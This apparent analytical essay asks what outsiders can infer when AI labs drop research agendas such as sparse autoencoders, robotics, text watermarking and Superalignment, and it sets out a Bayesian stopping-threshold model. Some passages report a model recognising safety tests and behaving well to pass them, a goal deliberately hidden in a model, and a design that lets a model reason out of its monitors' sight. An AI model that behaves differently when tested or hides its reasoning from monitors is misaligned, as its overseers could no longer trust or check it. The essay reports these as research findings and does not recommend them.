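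Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. The others were the failures on other tasks, the known technical defects of SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes. He said his team disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved. He himself thought that because people want to detect harmful intent, it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAEs were poor.

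Marks is more convincing about what the sparse detectors can show. Smith and colleagues had themselves written that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sparse detectors would lose to a linear probe 90% of the time if SAEs capture a model's concepts badly, and 70% of the time if they capture them well. A loss then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, so it should move someone from 50% to about 56% confidence that SAEs capture concepts badly.

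However, his objection does not apply to the probe that the team trained on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe could use everything the SAE had kept, so the number of concepts it depended on was not the issue. It still did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular. The exchange focused much more on the sparse detectors, though the reconstruction result is better evidence about SAEs themselves.

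Nanda's reply is strongest on the question of whether SAEs are useful for detecting things researchers can already name, because for that purpose it doesn't matter why they lost. In the same discussion, Marks granted that people who had counted on SAEs for a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking probably did need to change their minds considerably. He had never hoped for such an account himself, and had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations.

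### What the decision adds for someone who has read the results

If the published results contained everything the team knew, its decision would add no further evidence. The results come unusually close to that. The team used an openly released model and SAEs it had released itself, so other researchers can repeat most of the experiment, although one of the test datasets was internal to Google. Smith and colleagues also included material that they did not consider suitable for a paper and that labs usually leave out, such as the variations in training that made no difference.

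The team had some private evidence, since it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and must have tried things it never published. Nanda also told Clymer that he had a decent idea of what other researchers were working on, and that none of it seemed likely to change his mind. Outsiders could not check this because much of that work was unpublished. Such private evidence justifies taking the team's forecast a little more seriously than the experiment alone would.

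The team's long experience with SAEs is weaker evidence than its length suggests. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team blamed itself for significant tactical errors. It had spent months trying to improve reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score was worth, and had learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of a model. The slow progress of early 2024 is therefore better evidence about how the team measured its work than about SAEs. The team learned most of its lessons later, by trying SAEs on tasks, and published much of what it learned.

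The decision also depended on the team's alternatives. It wanted to compare the internals of different models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. These projects could have become more attractive without SAEs becoming any worse. A student choosing a thesis topic should also weigh SAEs against the alternatives, but one with different skills and less computing power might reach a different conclusion.

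The team denied that it had changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to choose its work. Employees could hardly have said otherwise in public, so the denial is weak evidence on its own. The published experiment is better evidence because the SAEs performed worse than a method that outsiders can run themselves, and would have done so whatever Google's managers wanted.

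The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the published results support the claim that SAEs will not become a central tool of interpretability, with a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who starts at even odds should then give SAEs a 25% chance of becoming central. If the decision adds the team's unpublished experience and judgement, it might deserve a further ratio of 1.2, which lowers the chance to about 22%. A reader who instead treats the decision as new evidence of the same strength as the results would multiply by 3 again and end at 10%. These ratios are illustrative, but the ratio for the decision should be close to 1 whenever a lab has published this much.

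### Amodei's essay in favour of interpretability

In April 2025, the month after DeepMind's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay calling for more interpretability research. DeepMind, meanwhile, appeared to be leaving the field.

But the two signals are compatible, because they concern different things. Amodei was backing interpretability as a whole, while DeepMind's team had lowered the priority of basic research on one method, sparse autoencoders. The team kept working on interpretability, and Smith and colleagues still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem.

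Nanda told Clymer that Anthropic was a fair bit keener than he was on understanding models completely. SAEs had been the leading hope for doing that, so Amodei's essay supporting interpretability is some evidence that well-informed people at another lab had not reached DeepMind's conclusion. It is weak evidence about SAEs, though, because a chief executive can want a problem solved urgently without having a view on whether a particular tool will solve it, and Amodei was making the case for a field rather than comparing SAEs with linear probes. The essay is stronger evidence against a broader rumour that frontier labs had privately found interpretability to be hopeless.

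### How SAEs have fared since

The team's forecast held up well over the following nine months, especially for tasks in which researchers already know what they are looking for. The most telling case came from Anthropic, which had no stake in DeepMind being right. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them.

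According to Google DeepMind, a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic dealt with this in the audit by steering. The team took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did not beat this very simple method, although the DeepMind researchers wrote that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept.

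This result came from a different lab, model and task, so it is much more independent of the March experiment than the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. But it comes from a single audit, and the lesson about SAEs came from the people whose decision it supported. At least one other result favored SAEs. DeepMind's researchers noted that Nguyen and colleagues had found SAEs better for building classifiers that spot personal information, although SAEs did worse when the data was only in English.

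The team had also correctly predicted that SAEs would stay useful for exploration. Researchers used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than linear probes and steering when the researcher knew which concept she wanted. Simple methods have since caught up on some of the exploratory work too. Marks pointed out that an ordinary semantic search of the training data did well at finding the hidden goal.

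Smith and colleagues had also expected linear probes to be a practical way to monitor frontier models cheaply. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". OpenAI's compulsory monitoring of its most capable models takes the same general approach, but it is not cheap.

In December 2025 the same team published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of every model in the Gemma 3 family. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* relayed the company's figures of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The company believed this was the largest set of open interpretability tools any AI lab had released. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs, and said it hoped the tools would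 be useful to others. An outsider who tracked only DeepMind's releases would have wrongly concluded that the lab had changed its mind.

McDougall and colleagues said they released the new SAEs in response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models behave. That demand fits the prediction that SAEs would remain a useful tool. It fits less well with the claim that the field had invested too much in them, but it doesn't settle the question, since a method can be popular and still yield little. The new SAEs were also trained with a method called Matryoshka, which reduces one of the known defects and which Smith and colleagues had described in March as a hopeful sign. At least one of the problems was therefore partly fixable, as they had said it might be.

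Their strongest suggestion, that SAEs might never transform interpretability, is still untested. Nine months is a short time to judge it, and a large lab's departure makes it somewhat less likely that anyone will develop the improvements that could refute it.

The December change of strategy went well beyond SAEs. The team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and decided to judge its work by progress on concrete safety problems, using whatever method was simplest. Marks had argued in the spring that much of the evidence against SAEs was really evidence about interpretability in general, and by the end of the year the team had reached a similarly broad conclusion about its own work. Someone who had read only the March decision, which focused on one method, would probably not have expected this.

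## Why stopping work differs from judging that an idea fails

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, it also said that others should continue some of that research. These positions are consistent, because a group can think that an idea has a fair chance of working and still have something better to do. Philosophers of science have terms for this difference, and we can roughly quantify it with a simple model of a lab's choice.

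### Pursuit and acceptance

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists take several easily confused attitudes towards a theory. Accepting a theory means believing it, or at least treating it as true, while pursuing it means working on it, for example by stating it more exactly, applying it to new cases or testing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) build on this distinction and note that scientists often pursue ideas they do not accept. Physicists still study the Ising model of a magnet, for example, although they know that it drastically simplifies real magnets.

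If scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory would get the work it needs to become well supported. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, gives the example of Copernicus, who had no finished theory to set against Ptolemy's when he began to argue that the Earth goes round the Sun. On Eli Lichtenstein's reading, which Fischer uses, Copernicus was comparing what further work on each system would produce, and judged that more repairs were unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different basic idea.

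*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that deciding to pursue a theory is different from accepting it by a lower standard, because scientists who applied a lower standard to the same criteria would always end up pursuing the best-established theory. People can also work on a hypothesis while doubting both it and the evidence for it.

A lab that drops an agenda may have concluded that it is not worth the resources it would take, or only that another project is a better use of them. Fischer points out that a fruitful theory may not be worth pursuing if others are more fruitful, while a less fruitful one may be worth pursuing if nothing better is available. Outsiders who hear only that a lab has stopped cannot tell which judgement it made.

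### Why stopping is still some evidence

A lab's decision to stop pursuing an idea is still some evidence that the idea doesn't work. Duerr and Fischer, following the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce, treat pursuit as an investment. Researchers weigh the resources a project needs against its expected gain, which depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the project is to achieve them. An idea that looks less likely to succeed is therefore less worth pursuing, other things being equal. If a lab's estimates of success are any good, they will tend to be lower for agendas that fail, so the lab will drop failing agendas more often than working ones, and the likelihood ratio will be above 1.

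This objection is correct. A sensible decision about resources takes the chance of success into account, which weakens the common defence that a lab "only" made a decision about resources.

The chance of success matters much less when a negative result would be nearly as valuable as a positive one. Duerr and Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether or not the particle existed. If a government had cancelled the collider, nobody could have inferred that it doubted the particle's existence. The chance of success matters more to a company that needs a working lie detector, because it gains much less from learning that one approach does not work.

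### The continuation threshold

A lab's choice between continuing and stopping depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the agenda works, in the lab's own view, given everything it knows.
- V is the value to the lab if the agenda works.
- c is the cost of continuing.
- U is the value, after costs, of the best other use of the same people and computing power.

Assume for simplicity that an agenda that fails is worth nothing. Continuing then has an expected value of pV − c, and the lab continues as long as this is more than it could get elsewhere:

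pV − c > U

Adding c to both sides and dividing by V gives:

p > (U + c)/V

The lab stops when p falls below its continuation threshold, (U + c)/V. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021), a study of drug developers, starts from the same stopping rule.

Suppose that an agenda is worth V = 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, continuing it uses resources worth c = 1, and the best other project is worth U = 1. The lab continues unless it thinks the agenda has less than a (1 + 1)/10, or 20%, chance of working. If a much better project comes along and raises U to 7, the threshold rises to 80%, although nothing about the agenda has changed. A lab that is 75% confident in the agenda will now drop it, because continuing is worth 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 and the other project is worth 7. If U reached 9, the lab would gain nothing by continuing even if it were certain that the agenda worked.

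### What outsiders learn at different thresholds

To see how the threshold affects the likelihood ratio, suppose that an agenda is equally likely to work or fail, and that everyone knows this. The lab then gets a signal, a single number that summarises its private evidence. The signal follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 if the agenda works or −1 if it fails. About 16% of working agendas therefore give a negative signal.

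The lab updates by Bayes' rule. For a signal s, the height of the "works" curve divided by the height of the "fails" curve is e²ˢ. Since the lab started at even odds, this ratio is also its new odds that the agenda works. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, which e²ˢ reaches when s is about −0.69. The lab therefore stops if s is below −0.69, which happens with 62% of failing agendas and 4.5% of working ones. Dividing the unrounded figures gives a likelihood ratio of about 13.7, so an outsider who hears that the lab has stopped should put the chance that the agenda works at 7%.

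With a threshold of 0.8, the lab stops unless the signal is above +0.69. It now drops 95% of failing agendas, but also 38% of working ones.

| Continuation threshold | Failing agendas dropped | Working agendas dropped | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a dropped agenda works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 4.5% | 13.7 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 11% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 38% | 2.5 | 28% |

The better a lab's alternatives are, the less outsiders learn when it stops work on an agenda. A lab with a threshold of 0.2 stops only when it is pessimistic about the agenda. A lab with a threshold of 0.8 may have thought the agenda was hopeless or would probably work, and outsiders cannot tell which. The 28% in the table is the average of the lab's own estimates over all the cases in which it stops.

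Frontier labs tend to have very good alternatives to any one agenda. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reported that all of them were short of processing power for research and commercial work, so any agenda that uses a lot of it displaces something valuable. A university group usually has fewer alternatives. It also has worse evidence, but that may matter less than expected. If the means of its signal were only +0.5 and −0.5, and its threshold were 0.2, its decision to stop would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. That would still be much stronger evidence against the idea than the same decision by the better-informed lab with a threshold of 0.8.

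For the same reason, outsiders learn more when a lab with good alternatives continues. The chance that the agenda works is 93% if the lab with the 0.8 threshold continues, but only 72% if the lab with the 0.2 threshold does.

A short planning horizon also raises the threshold, because V is what success is worth to the lab now. Suppose an agenda would produce benefits in five years, and the lab halves the value of benefits that far away. V falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if the other project's benefits come soon enough to keep their full value. MIRI's leaders reasoned similarly in 2020 when they gave up on a slow programme partly because they thought human-level AI might arrive first.

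A lab's threshold can also rise while an agenda is under way. Suppose the lab has continued at a threshold of 20%, so outsiders put the chance of success at 72%. A better project then raises the threshold to 80%, and the lab stops without any new results from the old agenda. Outsiders can infer that the lab's estimate of success was between 20% and 80%. In this example, a third of working agendas and a third of failing ones get estimates in that range, so outsiders should return to 50%. They should be less optimistic than they were while the lab continued, but no more pessimistic than they were at the start.

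The calculations assume that outsiders know the threshold, but in practice outsiders have to guess it from what else the lab could be doing. The calculations also leave out reasons for stopping other than evidence about the idea. Including those reasons would usually bring the ratio closer to 1.

### Failed, too early or overtaken

A lab might stop because it now thinks the agenda is less likely to succeed, and the agenda may indeed fail. But a lab might also stop for two other reasons that are easy to mistake for failure.

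An agenda may have come too early, meaning that it would work if researchers had something that does not exist yet, such as a large dataset or much cheaper computing. The lab would have to pay for the missing piece itself, which raises c, or wait for it, which lowers V. "Too early" is a convenient description for any disappointing project, so it deserves little weight unless the lab names what was missing. If it does, outsiders can check whether much the same method works once the missing piece is available.

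Or the lab may have stopped because another method now reaches the same aim sooner or with fewer resources. This lowers V, because the lab gains only what the old method can add to the new one. If V fell from 10 to 2.5 in the earlier example, with c and U still at 1, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the agenda could be just as likely to work as before. Outsiders can test this explanation by checking whether such a method exists and does the same job.

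A doctoral student might reasonably leave the field in all three cases, but for different reasons. If the agenda came too early, she could return to it in a few years. If a substitute has overtaken it, the old method may still be useful to people who find the substitute too slow or expensive.

### OpenAI closes its first robotics team

OpenAI has stopped or reorganised its robotics work twice, for different stated reasons. Its early work produced Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) describes how the team trained the hand's control software in simulation, varying conditions such as friction and object weight so that it would cope with the real world. In the demonstration, researchers tied some of the fingers together and interfered with the hand using a plush giraffe.

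OpenAI shut down its robotics team in October 2020, a year after the Rubik's Cube video, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. Some later accounts date the closure to 2021, when it became public. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the work, gave two main reasons. The team could not get enough robot data, and OpenAI saw a more efficient route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) in large language models and training with human feedback.

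OpenAI's threshold for continuing robotics was probably high, because it was moving towards the language models that later made ChatGPT possible and already expected them to bring it closer to its main goal than robots would. Separately, the shortage of data made the robotics project less likely to succeed any time soon, because collecting data with real robots is slow and expensive.

The Robot Report also quotes Zaremba as saying that the team had thought "we could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but that from the perspective of AGI some components were missing. This is evidence against the version of the agenda in which robots learn mainly from data they generate themselves. It is weaker evidence against robot learning in general, because Zaremba was judging the work as a route to AGI, and a method that falls short of AGI could still produce a useful warehouse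 robot.

An outsider in 2021 who started at even odds and ignored OpenAI's alternatives might have used the ratio of 13.7 and concluded that robot learning had a 7% chance of working. The ratio for a high threshold would have given 28%. Neither figure is a measurement, but the second fits Zaremba's account much better.

### What happened after OpenAI left robotics

Other people carried on working on robot learning. Three of OpenAI's early researchers had founded Covariant in 2017, and it put robots in customers' warehouses to pick items. MIT Technology Review's *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn* (2024) reported that Covariant had trained a new model on years of data from these robots, together with text and videos from the internet. The founders said this solved the data shortage that OpenAI had blamed. The model was still fairly limited. When the reporter asked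 it to return a banana to a particular container, it picked up a sponge, an apple and several other things first.

Covariant's progress suggests that the shortage was real but that a company with robots in use could get around it. That supports the view that OpenAI's robotics research came too early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the same, according to The Decoder, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Covariant's progress is more useful evidence because the company supplied what Zaremba had said was missing and got better results, although the claim that it had solved the problem came from Covariant itself.

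OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024), relaying a Forbes report, quotes Peter Welinder, a vice president, as saying that the company had "always planned to come back to robotics". OpenAI's investments are better evidence than a claim made afterwards. Over the previous year, its startup fund had put money into several robotics companies, including Figure, which was building humanoid robots.

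OpenAI's return to robotics is strong evidence that it had not concluded that AI-controlled robots were a dead end, but it does not show that the original method was right. The new team was working with multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and OpenAI had not used these to train Dactyl. Robotics may have been premature in 2020 even if learning mostly from self-generated data would never have been enough.

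### The merger of November 2026

OpenAI's partnership with Figure ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own AI. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video app, but told Axios that Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the world "to advance robotics". The idea was that a model that can generate realistic video must have learned something about how objects move. By June, Altman was recruiting robotics engineers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, he said the robotics team had grown out of that simulation research.

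In November, Shao reported in Fortune that OpenAI no longer had a stand-alone robotics team (*OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had joined its main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams had moved to the Applied organisation under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

When OpenAI disbanded its robotics team, a spokesperson said that robotics remained a core part of the company's long-term vision and presented the change as a commitment to it. The company explained that its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best approach was to build on models such as Sora, but had since found that general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, reported that David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, said on X that robotics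 research was continuing and that 15 robotics jobs were open, out of more than 800 openings across the company.

OpenAI still plans to build a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show in public in 2027, so on this evidence it has not abandoned robotics. It seems to have dropped a narrower agenda, the plan for a separate team to develop robot control from video models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

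### Whether general models have overtaken specialised ones

Outsiders can check OpenAI's stated reason because other groups have tested Astra on robot tasks. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports Nvidia researchers' results on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks in which a robot follows written instructions to handle objects. The researchers did not train Astra on any robot data for the test. Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% with a more direct form of control. The best specialised robot model on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not run that model itself.

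*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found a smaller advantage on the same benchmark. Astra scored 57.1% with a standard compute budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. Its lead over the 51.0% model therefore ranges from about 6 to 24 percentage points, depending on its setup and compute budget. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) also warns against generalizing from Astra's success to all frontier language models, so a lab without a comparable model may have no reason to copy OpenAI's decision.

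Speed and cost are much bigger problems for the substitute. In Nvidia's test, each success in the Codex session cost about $36. Direct control cost about $2 per success, but each decision took nearly 19 seconds on average, whereas the specialised models Nvidia ran needed only milliseconds. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), controlling a simulated robot for 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging about 40 seconds each. The total wait was more than two and a half hours. The team paused the simulation during that time, which would be impossible with a real robot that was falling.

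Astra is also weak at the kind of task that made OpenAI's first robotics team famous. The Galbot researchers found that it struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers when manipulating an object directly. They got better results by combining Astra with other control methods, succeeding in five of ten trials. They concluded that Astra often makes useful decisions about what to do but cannot yet reliably control the movements.

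Astra therefore seems to have overtaken specialised models at deciding what a robot should do, at least in simulation, but not at fast physical control. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports similar doubts from the experts Fortune interviewed. Shi still saw a need for small, specialised models that run on the robot's own computer. Pete Florence, whose company Generalist trains general models for robots, said it was unclear whether any current model would dominate robotics in the long run, though he has a commercial interest in the answer.

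OpenAI's stated reason is plausible but may not be the whole reason. The company had reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests". Both the pressure to save money and the arrival of a substitute would have raised OpenAI's threshold for continuing the work, without making specialised robot models any less likely to succeed. A robotics researcher elsewhere should pay much more attention to Astra's test results than to OpenAI's decision to merge a team. If her robot has to react within milliseconds, those results are a reason to keep working on specialised models.

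## Product, staffing and political reasons for dropping an agenda

The continuation threshold models a lab as a single decision-maker comparing an agenda's value with its cost. In a real company, an agenda may end because a sales team worries about losing customers, another group needs the computing power, or the agenda's main defender falls out with the chief executive. Such an ending gives no evidence about the idea only if the same reason would have been just as likely to end the agenda had it been working. Outsiders often call these reasons non-evidential, but that is harder to show than it sounds.

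### The ChatGPT watermark

A lab can drop an agenda for commercial reasons even after the research has gone well and the method is finished. If the method would annoy customers, the lab may not approve its release, and the team then moves on to something the company will use.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI could reliably detect text written by ChatGPT but had not released the tool, though one person told the newspaper it was "just a matter of pressing a button." ChatGPT writes by choosing each token from several likely candidates. OpenAI's method slightly alters those choices, leaving a statistical pattern, or watermark, that a detector can find. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the Journal's finding that staff had argued over the project for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one.

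Daily Nous and Information Age both give a figure of 99.9% effectiveness, but it comes from the Journal's reporting, so it counts as one piece of evidence. The figure also doesn't distinguish between ChatGPT texts the detector misses and human writing it wrongly flags. Outsiders could not measure either error because the tool was never released.

The public liked the idea of a detector more than ChatGPT's users did. *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Journal's report that people worldwide supported the idea by four to one in a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023. Digital Trends reported that 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to be unreliable and lead to false accusations, and that 30% would switch to another model if OpenAI introduced it. In other accounts of the survey, the 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if a rival had no watermark. The Journal described staff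 as torn between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

OpenAI gave different reasons. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it wrote that it had prioritised tools for marking images and sound. It also described the weaknesses of its text watermark, which The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) summarised. The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters between the words and then deleting them. OpenAI called removing it "trivial". It also worried that the watermark could be unfair to non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

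False alarms were a further concern, since even a low error rate produces many errors when enough people use a tool. A hypothetical detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand human-written essays would produce 10,000 false accusations across ten million such essays.

Even if these technical objections are right, a watermark could still be very accurate on text that nobody has tried to disguise, so whether the agenda works depends on its aim. A watermark could catch many students who paste in an essay unchanged and still miss a propaganda operation that runs everything through a second model. Brookings, a think tank, similarly described watermarks in general as mainly useful for identifying content from popular models and of limited use in high-stakes settings. That supports OpenAI's account of the limits but doesn't explain why it withheld a tool that might have helped teachers.

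The commercial reason also depends on how well the watermark works. An accurate watermark could drive away users who don't want to be caught, so a lab that fears losing them has more reason to withhold a good detector than a bad one. But users also fear false accusations, which gives the lab more reason to withhold a bad detector, because it makes more of them. Outsiders don't know which fear mattered more to OpenAI, so they can't say whether the delay should make them more or less confident in the method.

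OpenAI released an earlier detector, a classifier, in early 2023 and withdrew it after six months, citing its low accuracy. The published error rates supported that technical explanation. Information Age reported that the classifier identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If half the essays in a set came from AI, about one in four of those it flagged would have been written by humans. The watermark project, by contrast, left behind a finished prototype, customer surveys and leaked documents, which are the evidence to expect when a company is worried about its product.

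OpenAI had not abandoned watermarking by the definition used here. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes OpenAI's statement that it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives. In 2026 the company began adding watermarks to audio. An update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 5 October that it was extending watermarking to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act. It is unclear whether the text watermark uses the method from 2023. A legal duty changes what a company gains from releasing a tool, even if the tool stays the same, and users have less reason to switch to rivals bound by the same duty. OpenAI's change of course therefore fits the commercial explanation well, though the technology may also have improved.

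### The Superalignment team and its compute

An agenda that loses its resources usually ends gradually. The best-known researchers leave, sometimes explaining why in a public post, and the people who remain cannot finish what the others started.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured. In December the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are.

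In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. That summer OpenAI told US senators that the 20% had always been for safety efforts across the company, and that it was keeping the commitment.

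The original announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20% compute pledge in the same sentence, and many people took the compute to be the team's. But it also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem. The pledge was a share of the compute secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, so a fast-growing company could keep it while giving safety a shrinking share of its total compute.

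OpenAI's reply does not contradict Leike's complaint, because the company could have spent the promised compute on other safety work while his team had too little. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the team lacked compute, but much less confident about why.

Leike blamed the company's priorities. If he was right, the team's limited results are weak evidence about its ideas, because a team that cannot run its experiments will achieve little whether its ideas are good or bad. Leadership might instead have found the early results unimpressive and given the compute to someone else, which Leike would have been unlikely to report. But the team closed less than a year into a four-year programme, which was early to conclude that its ideas had failed.

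Internal politics is another possible explanation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. About 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return, and he was soon reinstated. According to Transformer, Leike and his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed, though Leike did call on the board to resign. Some of the team's leading members were therefore on awkward terms with management for reasons unrelated to their experiments.

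By the time the team closed, it had also lost many of the people who knew the work. William Saunders had resigned in February, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking information. A December 2023 post announcing grants for external superalignment research had ten contributors outside administration and communications, and Transformer found that only three of them were still at OpenAI.

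Research on the team's ideas continued after the team ended. OpenAI had said it would absorb the work, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue what he called the superalignment mission, including research on weak models supervising strong ones. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, followed in August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, though he left Anthropic within months. Other agendas have also continued elsewhere. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute kept working on debate, in which two models argue before a judge, after OpenAI pulled back from it.

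Leike's decision to continue is modest evidence that he had not seen the agenda fail. He knew the unpublished results and could have worked on almost anything. But his skills and reputation were tied to the agenda, so he might well have continued even after discouraging results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in his position would continue 80% of the time after good private results and 50% after bad ones. His decision would then be 1.6 times as likely after good results as after bad ones. It would be weaker evidence for the agenda itself, since agendas with good early results can still fail.

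### The merger of safety into research

A company can also drop an agenda when it changes who decides that agenda's budget. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

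Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes him as saying that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Both statements, like most of what outsiders know about the merger, come from a single Wired report.

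The merger is almost no evidence about any particular agenda, because it moved all the safety teams at once, whatever their results. It may still affect which agendas continue. A manager responsible for both research and safety may favour work needed for the next launch, and long-term agendas would then shrink without new evidence against them. But the merger could also give safety researchers earlier access to new models, which is essential for some agendas.

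Reorganisations are also easy to reverse. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread its preparedness work across several teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that the company had hired a new head of preparedness by the time of the merger. Within weeks there was a new dispute over whether the Preparedness team still existed.

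### The dismissals of October 2026

Among the political cases, chain-of-thought monitoring is the agenda with the most at stake. OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps before answering. People or other models can check this chain of thought for signs of planned misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Their co-authors included Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

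Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni later joined OpenAI, where the method soon became harder to apply. In GPT-6 Astra, information can pass back from later layers to earlier ones before the model writes its next token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* says this seems to make a model more capable and cheaper to run, but also lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model. Pachocki argued that the change was limited, because the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

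By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. It resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni said he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he had also shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was working with METR, the non-profit investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help.

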